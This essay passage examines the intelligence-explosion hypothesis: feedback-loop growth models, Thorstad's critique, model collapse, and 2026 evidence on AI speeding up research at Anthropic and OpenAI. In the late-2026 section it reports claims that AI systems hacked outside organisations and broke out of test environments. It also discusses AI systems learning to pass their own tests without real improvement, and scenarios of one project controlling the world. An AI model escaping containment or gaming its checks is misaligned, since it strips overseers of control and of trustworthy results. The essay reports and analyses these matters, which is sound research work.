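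A shrinking doubling time alone is not enough for a singularity. In the yearly sequence above, the doubling time falls from 1 year to about 5 weeks within five rounds, but the generation time never changes, so no singularity is possible.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, built a delay into a separate model and also found that it limits the speed. The model's reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, compares how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones from cycle to cycle, and below 1 their effect dies away. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year. More chips and researchers bring growth closer to that limit,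 but only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise the limit.

In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as research approaches the limits of the current approach, so the number eventually falls below 1 and the runaway phase ends. A scientific breakthrough could start another. The number can be above 1 for a group of laboratories even if it is below 1 for each laboratory alone. If two laboratories each have a number of 0.8 from their own work and get another 0.3 from each other's, the number for the pair is 1.1.

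How much this matters depends on the strength of the feedback. In Burtsev's simulations, the time between human-level AI and superintelligence is 72 years without feedback, about 12 years with fairly weak feedback and less than six months with strong feedback. But Burtsev chose these strengths to show the range of possible behaviour, and nobody has measured the real strength.

### Three feedback loops

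So far A has stood for a single quantity with a single generation time. But Forethought, a research group, distinguishes between software, chip technology and chip production loops, which run at very different speeds. Software includes training methods, data and the programs around a model. In the chip production loop, robots would build and run the factories and even mine the raw materials.

Forethought expects companies to automate software first, then chip technology and finally chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect the data they need from their own staff. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and chip production requires advanced robots.

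Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself. The table combines these odds with Forethought's estimates of the delays and of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. The limits are measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

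| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | many months to change the factories and make enough new chips | about 65% | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 10^5 times |

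The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if they also improve robot design even slightly, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Forethought estimates that the two chip loops and the software loop together have about a 90 percent chance of sustaining acceleration. It calls its numbers very rough, and they don't account for regulation or war.

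The ceilings are also rough estimates. For software, Forethought assumes that the first AI system to match top human experts will need 10^29 calculations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10^24. Matching human learning would therefore reduce the calculations needed by a factor of 10^5, and Forethought guesses that software could improve by another factor of 10^7 beyond the brain, for a total of 10^12. In recent years, a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute has produced an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the software loop might have room for four such advances. The ceiling for chips comes mainly from the minimum energy that a conventional computation needs. Chip production could grow by a further factor of 10^9 if people captured all the sun's energy from space.

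An explosion could stop far below these limits. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network may be much less capable than the best possible AI, and that training data leaves out a lot, especially what people never put into words. A particular explosion might also stall because of some weakness in the system that started it.

Improvement could therefore unfold in several ways. In Forethought's gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak, so acceleration has to wait for robots and factories. In its bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about 1,000-fold and then slows down, and the chip loops take over later. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

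### How strong is the software loop?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, focuses on software because software could improve even if nobody made another chip. The paper illustrates the question with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and enough papers double the number of researchers the same chips can run.

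Suppose each researcher writes one paper a month, and the number of researchers starts at one and doubles repeatedly. If the first doubling takes 2 papers, the second 6 and the third 18, they last 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and if the pattern continues, the model reaches a singularity after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last.

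To estimate this for real software, Eth and Davidson ask how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles once. They also call this number r, but it isn't the exponent in Ord's equation, so I'll call it the "software return" here. In Jones's terms, the software return is λ ÷ β. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.3, it is about 1.7, while Ord's exponent is 1.2. Both are 1 when λ equals β, so acceleration begins at the same point by either measure.

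If the software return is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If the return is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model reaches its singularity after about 81 days.

Researchers can estimate today's software return by comparing how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. The research group Epoch did this for image recognition, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field, and got 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs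 that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median improvement of 28 percent a year by roughly 7 percent growth in computer science degrees and programming jobs. They get 4 but advise readers to treat this estimate with particular caution.

Most of these numbers measure only efficiency, which means doing the same task with less computing power. Better scaffolds and new abilities also count as progress, and Eth and Davidson think each might as much as double the software return. Their best guess is therefore between 1 and 4, which they then lower to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year.

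At a return of 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last, while at 2 it would take about 29 percent less time. So the evidence is compatible with improvement either slowing down or running away, and the adjustments up and down are about as large as the measured values. The return must eventually fall below 1, since software can't improve forever on the same chips.

### Is there enough computing power?

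Sceptics of a software explosion object that AI research depends on experiments, which need chips. Millions of automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Past progress is a poor guide because software and hardware improved together, and the growing supply of hardware may have caused much of the progress in software. Human researchers may also have found many easy improvements just because each new generation of hardware let them experiment at a new scale, which would no longer happen if hardware were fixed.

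AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. If a system takes thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts.

Forethought has several replies. More efficient software lets a fixed supply of chips run more experiments each year. Small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before running them and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Or they could concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better scaffolds.

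These replies make the bottleneck less severe, but they depend on small experiments being informative. If a new training method shows its value only in models as large as the leading ones, the cost of testing it falls much more slowly, because companies tend to spend efficiency gains on making the leading models more capable. Eth and Davidson say it is an open question whether small experiments are informative enough. Researchers could begin to answer it by checking whether past advances, such as the network design behind today's language models, depended on newly available hardware.

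### Does training take too long?

Even if AI systems had excellent ideas, they would have to train a new model to benefit from most of them, and training a leading model takes months. Forethought thinks the fastest of Bostrom's scenarios, a leap to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, is very unlikely because of this delay and the limited supply of chips.

Eth and Davidson reply that companies could spend some of their efficiency gains on speed. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can train its next model with 10 times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time. They argue that if each training run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a software explosion without preventing it.

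Ord's theorem matters here because rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter without producing a singularity. Their durations must shrink quickly enough for the total to be finite, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum well above zero.

But a minimum training time can still be short enough to allow enormous growth. Forethought's ceiling of a 10^12-fold improvement in software is about 40 doublings. If each new model brings one doubling and training can never take less than 3 months, reaching the ceiling takes about 10 years. If the minimum is one week, it takes about 40 weeks. Neither case involves a singularity, but society would have far less time to react in the second. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would produce a decade of progress each year.

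### Several loops at once

A feedback loop too weak to run away by itself may do so when combined with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, extends the economists' model to many fields of research that make one another more productive. For example, better software can speed up chip research, and better chips can speed up software research. The model also includes an economic loop, since a richer economy can pay for more research. In the model, growth becomes super-exponential if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns to research.

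The working paper runs a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other fields. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, because a task that AI can't do would hold back all the others for as long as it remained.

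If Ord is right, the six-year date shouldn't be taken literally either. He objects that these models let improvements feed back continuously, so they produce a singularity even where growth would only be super-exponential. The simulation is stronger evidence that modest automation outside software could keep progress accelerating for several years than that progress would become unbounded in the sixth year. How long the acceleration lasted would depend on the delays in the feedback loops, and the physical loops that make a runaway more likely also have the longest delays.

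## Why do critics call the hypothesis speculative?

In all the models of runaway growth, improvement accelerates only if returns are high enough and delays are short enough. Most critics who call the singularity speculative accept the mathematics but doubt that anyone has shown these conditions to hold. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the most detailed case. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines will approach human intelligence, though other critics deny one or the other. He attacks only the claims about growth.

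### The burden of proof

In the version of the hypothesis that Thorstad criticizes, machines learn to increase their own general intelligence, which then grows at an accelerating rate until machines rather than people determine what happens to humanity. This would take enormous growth, and some proponents say machines would have to reach at least a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence.

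The growth also has to be fast. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20 years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Thorstad calls these claims extraordinary, meaning they are improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, so proponents need strong evidence to make them believable. Showing that such growth is physically possible isn't enough, because many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the population would become infinite by 2026. In 2026, the world has a little over 8 billion people, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the number would level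 off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Some of the best replies are in the discussion under *Summary*, a digest of the paper on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources. One reader pointed to an analysis by David Roodman (2020), which suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the long run, meaning that its percentage growth rate rose as it got bigger. The reader didn't think it extraordinary to expect this pattern to roughly continue. If it did, a very large increase in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of it.

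But population once followed the same pattern. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years population grew faster the larger it was. That pattern broke down within a few decades of von Foerster's forecast. This history is some reason not to treat accelerating growth as bizarre, but it also shows that a very old pattern can end quickly.

Another reader asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of explosion might be enough. The reply was that a short burst would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. But the significance of a short burst depends on where it starts. One that took machines from slightly below human ability to well above it could matter more than a long one that ended below it.

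### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, much as fishing does in a pond that is never restocked. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 only by doing far more research, because its productivity fell 18-fold.

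He argues that machines would have the same trouble because the difficulty lies in the problem, not the researcher. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

The reader who cited Roodman gave the economists' reply that research effort may grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's own examples, illustrates this. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If the research needed for a doubling rose 18-fold over that time, each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. If computers had done the research, so that each doubling also doubled the research effort, each would have taken only about 57 percent as long as the last.

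Real chipmaking would not have gone like that, because factories take years to build and a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't do twice as much research. But those objections are separate from the fall in research productivity. Even an 18-fold fall isn't enough by itself to show that self-improvement would slow down.

One objection is that bottlenecks could limit how much a system can improve. If nine-tenths of a program's running time could be eliminated but the rest could not be reduced, the program would run at most ten times as fast. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in software because people have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, which may be close to their best possible performance. He also expects them in hardware, which requires mining materials, building factories and generating power.

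He sometimes says that a bottleneck would slow an explosion and sometimes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt it. The arithmetic supports only the claim that it would slow one. A tenfold speed-up is still large, and the limit rises as soon as someone finds a way around the slow step. To prevent an explosion, a bottleneck would have to appear early and be very hard to remove.

Hardware also faces physical and financial limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad reports that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others thought it already had. Such limits guarantee that an intelligence explosion would eventually end. To show that it would end before machines became far more capable than people, Thorstad would need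 to estimate where the limits are. Forethought's rough estimates put them many orders of magnitude above today's systems.

### Do better computers mean smarter machines?

Thorstad's most original objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He relies on a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In every field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he argues that anyone who believes they did should explain what that means.

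However, whether progress is linear depends on the unit. The survey measured chess in Elo points, the rating system for chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (counting a draw as half a win), 800 points means 100 to 1 and 1,200 points means 1,000 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating its original version grow exponentially.

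Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that shows consistent exponential gains, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. The odds of winning, which come from the same games, are such a measure. But this does little to support his opponents' case, because anyone can turn steady gains into exponential ones by changing the unit. Changing the unit is also less natural for weather forecasts, because people already care about the error in degrees or the number of days ahead for which a forecast stays useful.

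An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster a better machine does the next piece of research, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure. Ord points out that recent economic models avoid this problem by measuring efficiency, which determines how many automated researchers the same chips can run. The reader who defended accelerating growth similarly said that the strongest arguments depend on the falling cost of a year's worth of research and need no measure of intelligence.

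Thorstad's objection still applies to the next step, from more researchers to cleverer ones. A million copies of a mediocre scientist might never do what one brilliant scientist could. Ord agrees that modelling an explosion of intelligence, not just of labour, remains an important gap.

### The evidence for Chalmers's and Bostrom's premises

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made. Even if the thesis held in the 1940s, that is almost no evidence that it would hold for the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines.

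Thorstad also thinks the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design such systems. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout doesn't fix the example. Turing was perhaps vastly better at design than an average person, so the difference that Chalmers calls small may have been large. These objections seriously weaken Chalmers's evidence. They don't show that the thesis is false, but Thorstad only needs to show that it is unsupported.

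Bostrom's argument needs a little more algebra. Once the machine does the work itself, the effort that goes into improving it grows in proportion to its intelligence (I). With constant recalcitrance, his ratio then gives only exponential growth. He gets a finite-time singularity by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I:

growth of I = I ÷ (1/I) = I²

He bases this assumption on Moore's law and progress in software. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays the same, each further unit of capacity must take less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that capacity is not intelligence and that effort did not stay the same, since doubling hardware capacity came to require 18 times as much research.

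The rise in research effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than it seems to. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed per unit of improvement, while the 18-fold rise is in effort per doubling. The last of the 21 doublings added about a million times as many transistors as the first, so the research needed for each added transistor fell more than 50,000-fold. If transistor counts were a good measure of intelligence, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's criticism therefore depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, which in turn depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

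Thorstad has a stronger case against Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom gives no reason to think that the gains from better hardware or more reading would be large and lasting enough to produce superintelligence. Thorstad notes that humanity as a whole already has the contents of the Library of Congress, which have brought only limited gains. Bostrom also suggests that one last software insight might be enough, or that machines might suddenly start to improve themselves once their general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad considers both possible, but says that without evidence they just restate the hypothesis.

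### A weaker hypothesis

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* responds to the recent philosophical criticism by conceding that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. But it still considers it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do by enough to affect safety.

The weaker hypothesis is much easier to defend than the extreme one. It could still be true if AI research sped up tenfold for two years and then hit a bottleneck, although the extreme hypothesis would then be false. Thorstad distinguishes the hypothesis he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

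The weaker hypothesis also supports fewer conclusions. Bostrom argued that one project could control the world because it would leave its rivals behind within days or months. Thorstad points out that if progress is slower, rivals have more time to compete and everyone else has more time to react. If the machines are also less powerful, anyone who fears human extinction has to explain how abilities such as hacking or persuasion would cause it.

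He adds that if the danger is far off, today's safety research may not suit the machines that eventually arrive. For example, safety methods designed for older AI systems based on logical rules might be largely irrelevant to today's neural networks. This objection doesn't apply to every version of the weaker hypothesis, because a smaller intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily happen later.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

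People who talk about intelligence doubling assume that it is a single quantity. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. This definition, which Thorstad mentions as one option, makes intelligence somewhat easier to measure, and Chollet built a set of abstract puzzles that researchers can use to test for intelligence in this sense.

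Chollet's definition separates intelligence from skill. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games may be less intelligent than a child who plays decently after twenty. The definition also changes what would count as an intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines had more skills only because it had done more training, it might not be more intelligent than the last. Evidence of an explosion would be a series of systems that each needed less experience than the one before to learn something unfamiliar.

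The mathematician Klainerman (2026) argues in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that standard measures of intelligence leave out too much. He lists abilities that IQ tests don't capture well, such as choosing worthwhile goals and knowing when to give up on an approach. The most important are questioning how a problem is posed and inventing new concepts. Niels Henrik Abel, for example, proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of the solutions to explain why, and his framework transformed algebra. A machine might be excellent at settling questions like Abel's without ever inventing a framework like Galois's.

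Klainerman argues that AI systems only get better at objectives that people give them, such as predicting the next word. He asks what objective could have led a machine to calculus or quantum mechanics. One possible answer is that evolution favoured survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who invented calculus. So a narrow objective can produce broad abilities, although that doesn't show that today's training methods will.

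Good's definition avoids part of the measurement problem, because a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would be ahead under any weighting of those activities. The growth claims are more vulnerable, because Chalmers conceded that whether they hold depends on the scale used. Speed is easier to measure, but Hutter distinguished it from intelligence.

### Models that learn from their own output

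In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) argues mathematically that a language model won't improve if it runs out of human writing and trains on its own text. In his model, each new system learns from a mixture of fresh real data and text produced by the current one. If there is no fresh data and the new system learns perfectly from unlimited text, it becomes an exact copy of the old one.

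A system that learns from a limited amount of another system's text can end up worse than that system. If one sentence in a thousand contains some rare word, and the next system learns from a thousand sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the word. A system that only imitates its sample would then never use the word, and no later generation could recover it. Over many generations, rare material disappears and errors build up with nothing to correct them, which researchers call model collapse.

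An earlier version of the paper claimed that collapse is inevitable if the share of fresh data falls towards zero. The revised version drops this claim because the outcome depends on the total correction the system receives. Without sampling errors, a fresh share of ½ in the first round, ⅓ in the second, ¼ in the third and so on would leave 1/(n + 1) of the original gap between the model and reality after n rounds. The gap therefore closes even though the share goes to zero. With shares of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never shrinks below half its original size.

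Zenil also ran an experiment in which AI systems had to find the hidden rule behind a sequence. A system that learned from its own answers predicted new cases with 54 percent accuracy and found the rule 2 percent of the time. With independent checks on randomly chosen cases, accuracy rose to 99 percent and the system found the rule 88 percent of the time. When the system chose which cases to check, both figures reached 100 percent. In all three conditions, the system's conclusions agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so the system that learned from its own answers had no internal sign that it was failing.

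The argument covers only models that learn to imitate their own output without any external check on its quality. Zenil exempts systems that play games with fixed rules, submit proofs to a reliable checker, test faster code against a trusted benchmark, or run real experiments. These exemptions cover most of what people mean by automated AI research, in which a system proposes a new training method and then tests whether it works.

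The paper's full title says the singularity is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", which means building explicit accounts of how something works and testing them. But Zenil accepts that an ordinary neural network could learn to do this, and he gives no date or probability for a singularity.

His argument does raise a harder problem for an intelligence explosion. As AI systems write more of their own tests, they may get better at passing the tests without getting better at anything else. A reliable proof checker can verify a proof, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a line of research is worth pursuing. For an explosion to go beyond easily checked tasks, AI systems would need some other way to recognise real improvement.

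### Sixty years without an explosion

*Humanity in the Age of AI* treats the lack of any intelligence explosion since 1965 as evidence against the hypothesis. It adds that AI progress is getting more expensive. Annual research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as the best models approached that score. The figures therefore can't show whether the models' abilities were also nearing a limit.

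Some of the paper's other evidence is out of date. The paper relies on OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, whose gains it says levelled off after a few extra steps of reasoning. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Even so, he sees no self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He discusses a program that rewrites its own software and another that improves algorithms used to train its underlying model, and says neither comes close to such acceleration.

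Klainerman compares building self-improving AI to creating life from ordinary chemicals, which biologists have attempted for seventy years. They have made progress with individual components, but reactions that work separately can fail when combined. Self-improving AI may have a similar problem, since combining a system that writes good code with one that designs good experiments doesn't necessarily produce a researcher. The comparison is a weaker guide to how AI will progress, because AI companies already have a working process for producing better models and can automate the human tasks in it one at a time, while biologists have no working artificial cell to start from.

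Sixty years without an intelligence explosion counts heavily against people who expected one soon, but only slightly against those who, like Chalmers, allowed centuries. Suppose that in 1965 someone thought there was a 50 percent chance that an explosion was possible and that, if it was, it was equally likely to happen in any of the next 200 years. By 2025, that 50 percent should have fallen to about 41 percent. If they had expected it within 75 years instead, it should have fallen to about 17 percent. The record is also little evidence of what happens once machines can do AI research as well as people, because for most of those sixty years they clearly couldn't.

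I. J. Good thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge's window runs until 2030 and Kurzweil's date is 2045, so neither has failed yet. Missed predictions are a good reason to distrust new ones that use the same methods, but Good's argument about what such a machine could do doesn't depend on when someone builds it.

Some recent claims are too vague to test. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote that June that we were past the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". In the passages Klainerman quotes, neither man specified what would have to happen, or by when, for his claim to be false.

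### The comparison with religion

Critics sometimes mock the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", after the moment when some Christians expect God to take believers to heaven. Some supporters' hopes do resemble religious ones. Kurzweil, whom Thorstad quotes, expected the singularity to end ageing, hunger and pollution and to make even death a "soluble problem". The young Yudkowsky called reaching it as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life". Some people pay companies to freeze their bodies in the hope that later technology will revive them. Ord, who takes intelligence explosions seriously, says that futurists often use the word "singularity" with "an almost mystical undertone".

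The resemblance may help to explain why the idea attracts people and why some of them accept it too easily. Someone who badly wants to live forever has a motive to overrate the evidence. But a belief held for bad reasons can still be true, so the resemblance can't show that the hypothesis is false. The resemblance is also much stronger for some versions than for others. Kurzweil promised an end to death, while Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

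It is more useful to ask whether believers say what would change their minds. The claim that nobody can understand anything beyond the singularity is hard to test because almost any future would be compatible with it. The economic models are easier to test, since someone could measure the returns to AI research and find that they are too low. Zenil also says that a system would count against his own view if it kept making discoveries in many fields by learning from its own output alone, with no independent checks.

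Critics can have metaphysical commitments too. Klainerman believes that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the human mind explores this larger reality. He also doubts that faith, intuition or moral sense can be reduced to calculation. These beliefs make it easier to think that no machine could match a human mind, but people who don't share them can still ask, as he does, how a machine would invent a new concept.

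## What does the evidence up to late 2026 show?

During 2026, several technology executives who had been predicting the singularity announced that it had begun. That year Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let outside researchers measure how much AI was speeding up its work. Most of the researchers concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI. That is far short of runaway improvement, though, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence secret.

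### Has the singularity already begun?

In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk later wrote on X that the singularity had arrived, and a few weeks after that Sam Altman of OpenAI took the same view, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such talk as speculative and "made up".

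Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that Musk based his claim on AI systems that had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. These events were surprises, so they best fit Vinge's meaning of the singularity, the point where prediction fails. They don't show an intelligence explosion, because a system that breaks out of a test environment hasn't designed a better system. Jon Crowcroft, who teaches communications systems at Cambridge, thinks the hacks show only that the companies had failed to isolate their models. That is a reasonable explanation of the hacks, but it doesn't explain how AI systems solved the mathematics problems.

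The Week paraphrases Altman as claiming that people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. This combines the event horizon with the intelligence explosion, and researchers can at least test for the intelligence explosion. Hassabis's reference to foothills suggests a long climb that has only just started. That is compatible with all three meanings of the singularity, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

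Nick Bostrom replied more cautiously that someone who falls into a black hole notices nothing special on crossing the event horizon, and that we might not notice the singularity either. If so, life still feeling normal is not evidence against Altman's view. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks today's systems can't keep learning as they work. He compares using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

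The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". He considered several meanings and rejected each one. He calls the idea that AI has passed the stage Good described "laughable". He also argues that technology hasn't escaped human control, because people could still switch the systems off, and that there is no sign of the age of abundance Musk keeps promising. Marcus doubts that the singularity will ever arrive in a single moment, and says that if it does, it won't be this decade.

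Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also listed ten tasks that an AI would have to do as well as the best human experts to count as generally intelligent, such as writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. These tasks are good tests of breadth but less useful for detecting an intelligence explosion. A system that was excellent at AI research could start one even if it could not write a good screenplay. It is also possible that a system could pass all ten tests and speed up research only a little.

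Lists of what AI can't do also go out of date quickly. Live Science cited a test based on the kind of unfamiliar puzzles that Chollet uses to measure intelligence. The best model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, while people score close to 100. Six weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under its standard conditions. The model scored 99.9 percent with features that OpenAI had designed to manage its context.

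The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns against trusting the feeling that something has just changed, which such a jump produces. The future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat from every point on an exponential curve, so people would feel they were at a turning point whenever they lived. He thinks we could recognise a singularity only in hindsight.

### Anthropic's figures about itself

AI companies have much better data than the public has on whether AI is speeding up AI research. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each of its engineers was producing eight times as much code per day as before. It added that this figure almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain, because counting lines of code measures quantity and ignores quality.

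Tom's Hardware reported two more of Anthropic's figures. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26 to 76 percent in six months. In another test, each new model has to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these numbers, and Anthropic had filed to go public a few days before it published them.

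How much more research does eight times as much code produce? In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published an analysis that uses a standard formula from economics. It divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is how many times as much research each person gets done, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. The symbol σ measures how easily extra code can make up for less of the other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula reduces to g^β. Eight times as much code means g is 8.

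If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time, the researcher now gets twice as much done, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If it took a fifth, the gain is only 1.5-fold, and if it took half, it is 2.8-fold. These figures assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code. If the total output is only four times as useful as before, a researcher who spent a third of the time coding gets 1.6 times as much done. The company as a whole may speed up even less, because experiments need chips as well as code.

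Staff estimates are much higher. Anthropic had estimated that AI made its staff about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that, taken literally, this would mean the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI help if each technical employee could do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely.

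In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used to argue that the risks from automated research were very low. METR said that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risks were very low, but for other reasons.

By October, Anthropic employees who voted in informal polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure from a few months earlier. If the whole company had sped up that much, it would have made a year's progress every month, but its test results show nothing like that pace. The employees may have been thinking of the tasks where AI helps most.

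In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads.

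OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, also in September. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

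### METR's investigation

The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't try the unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

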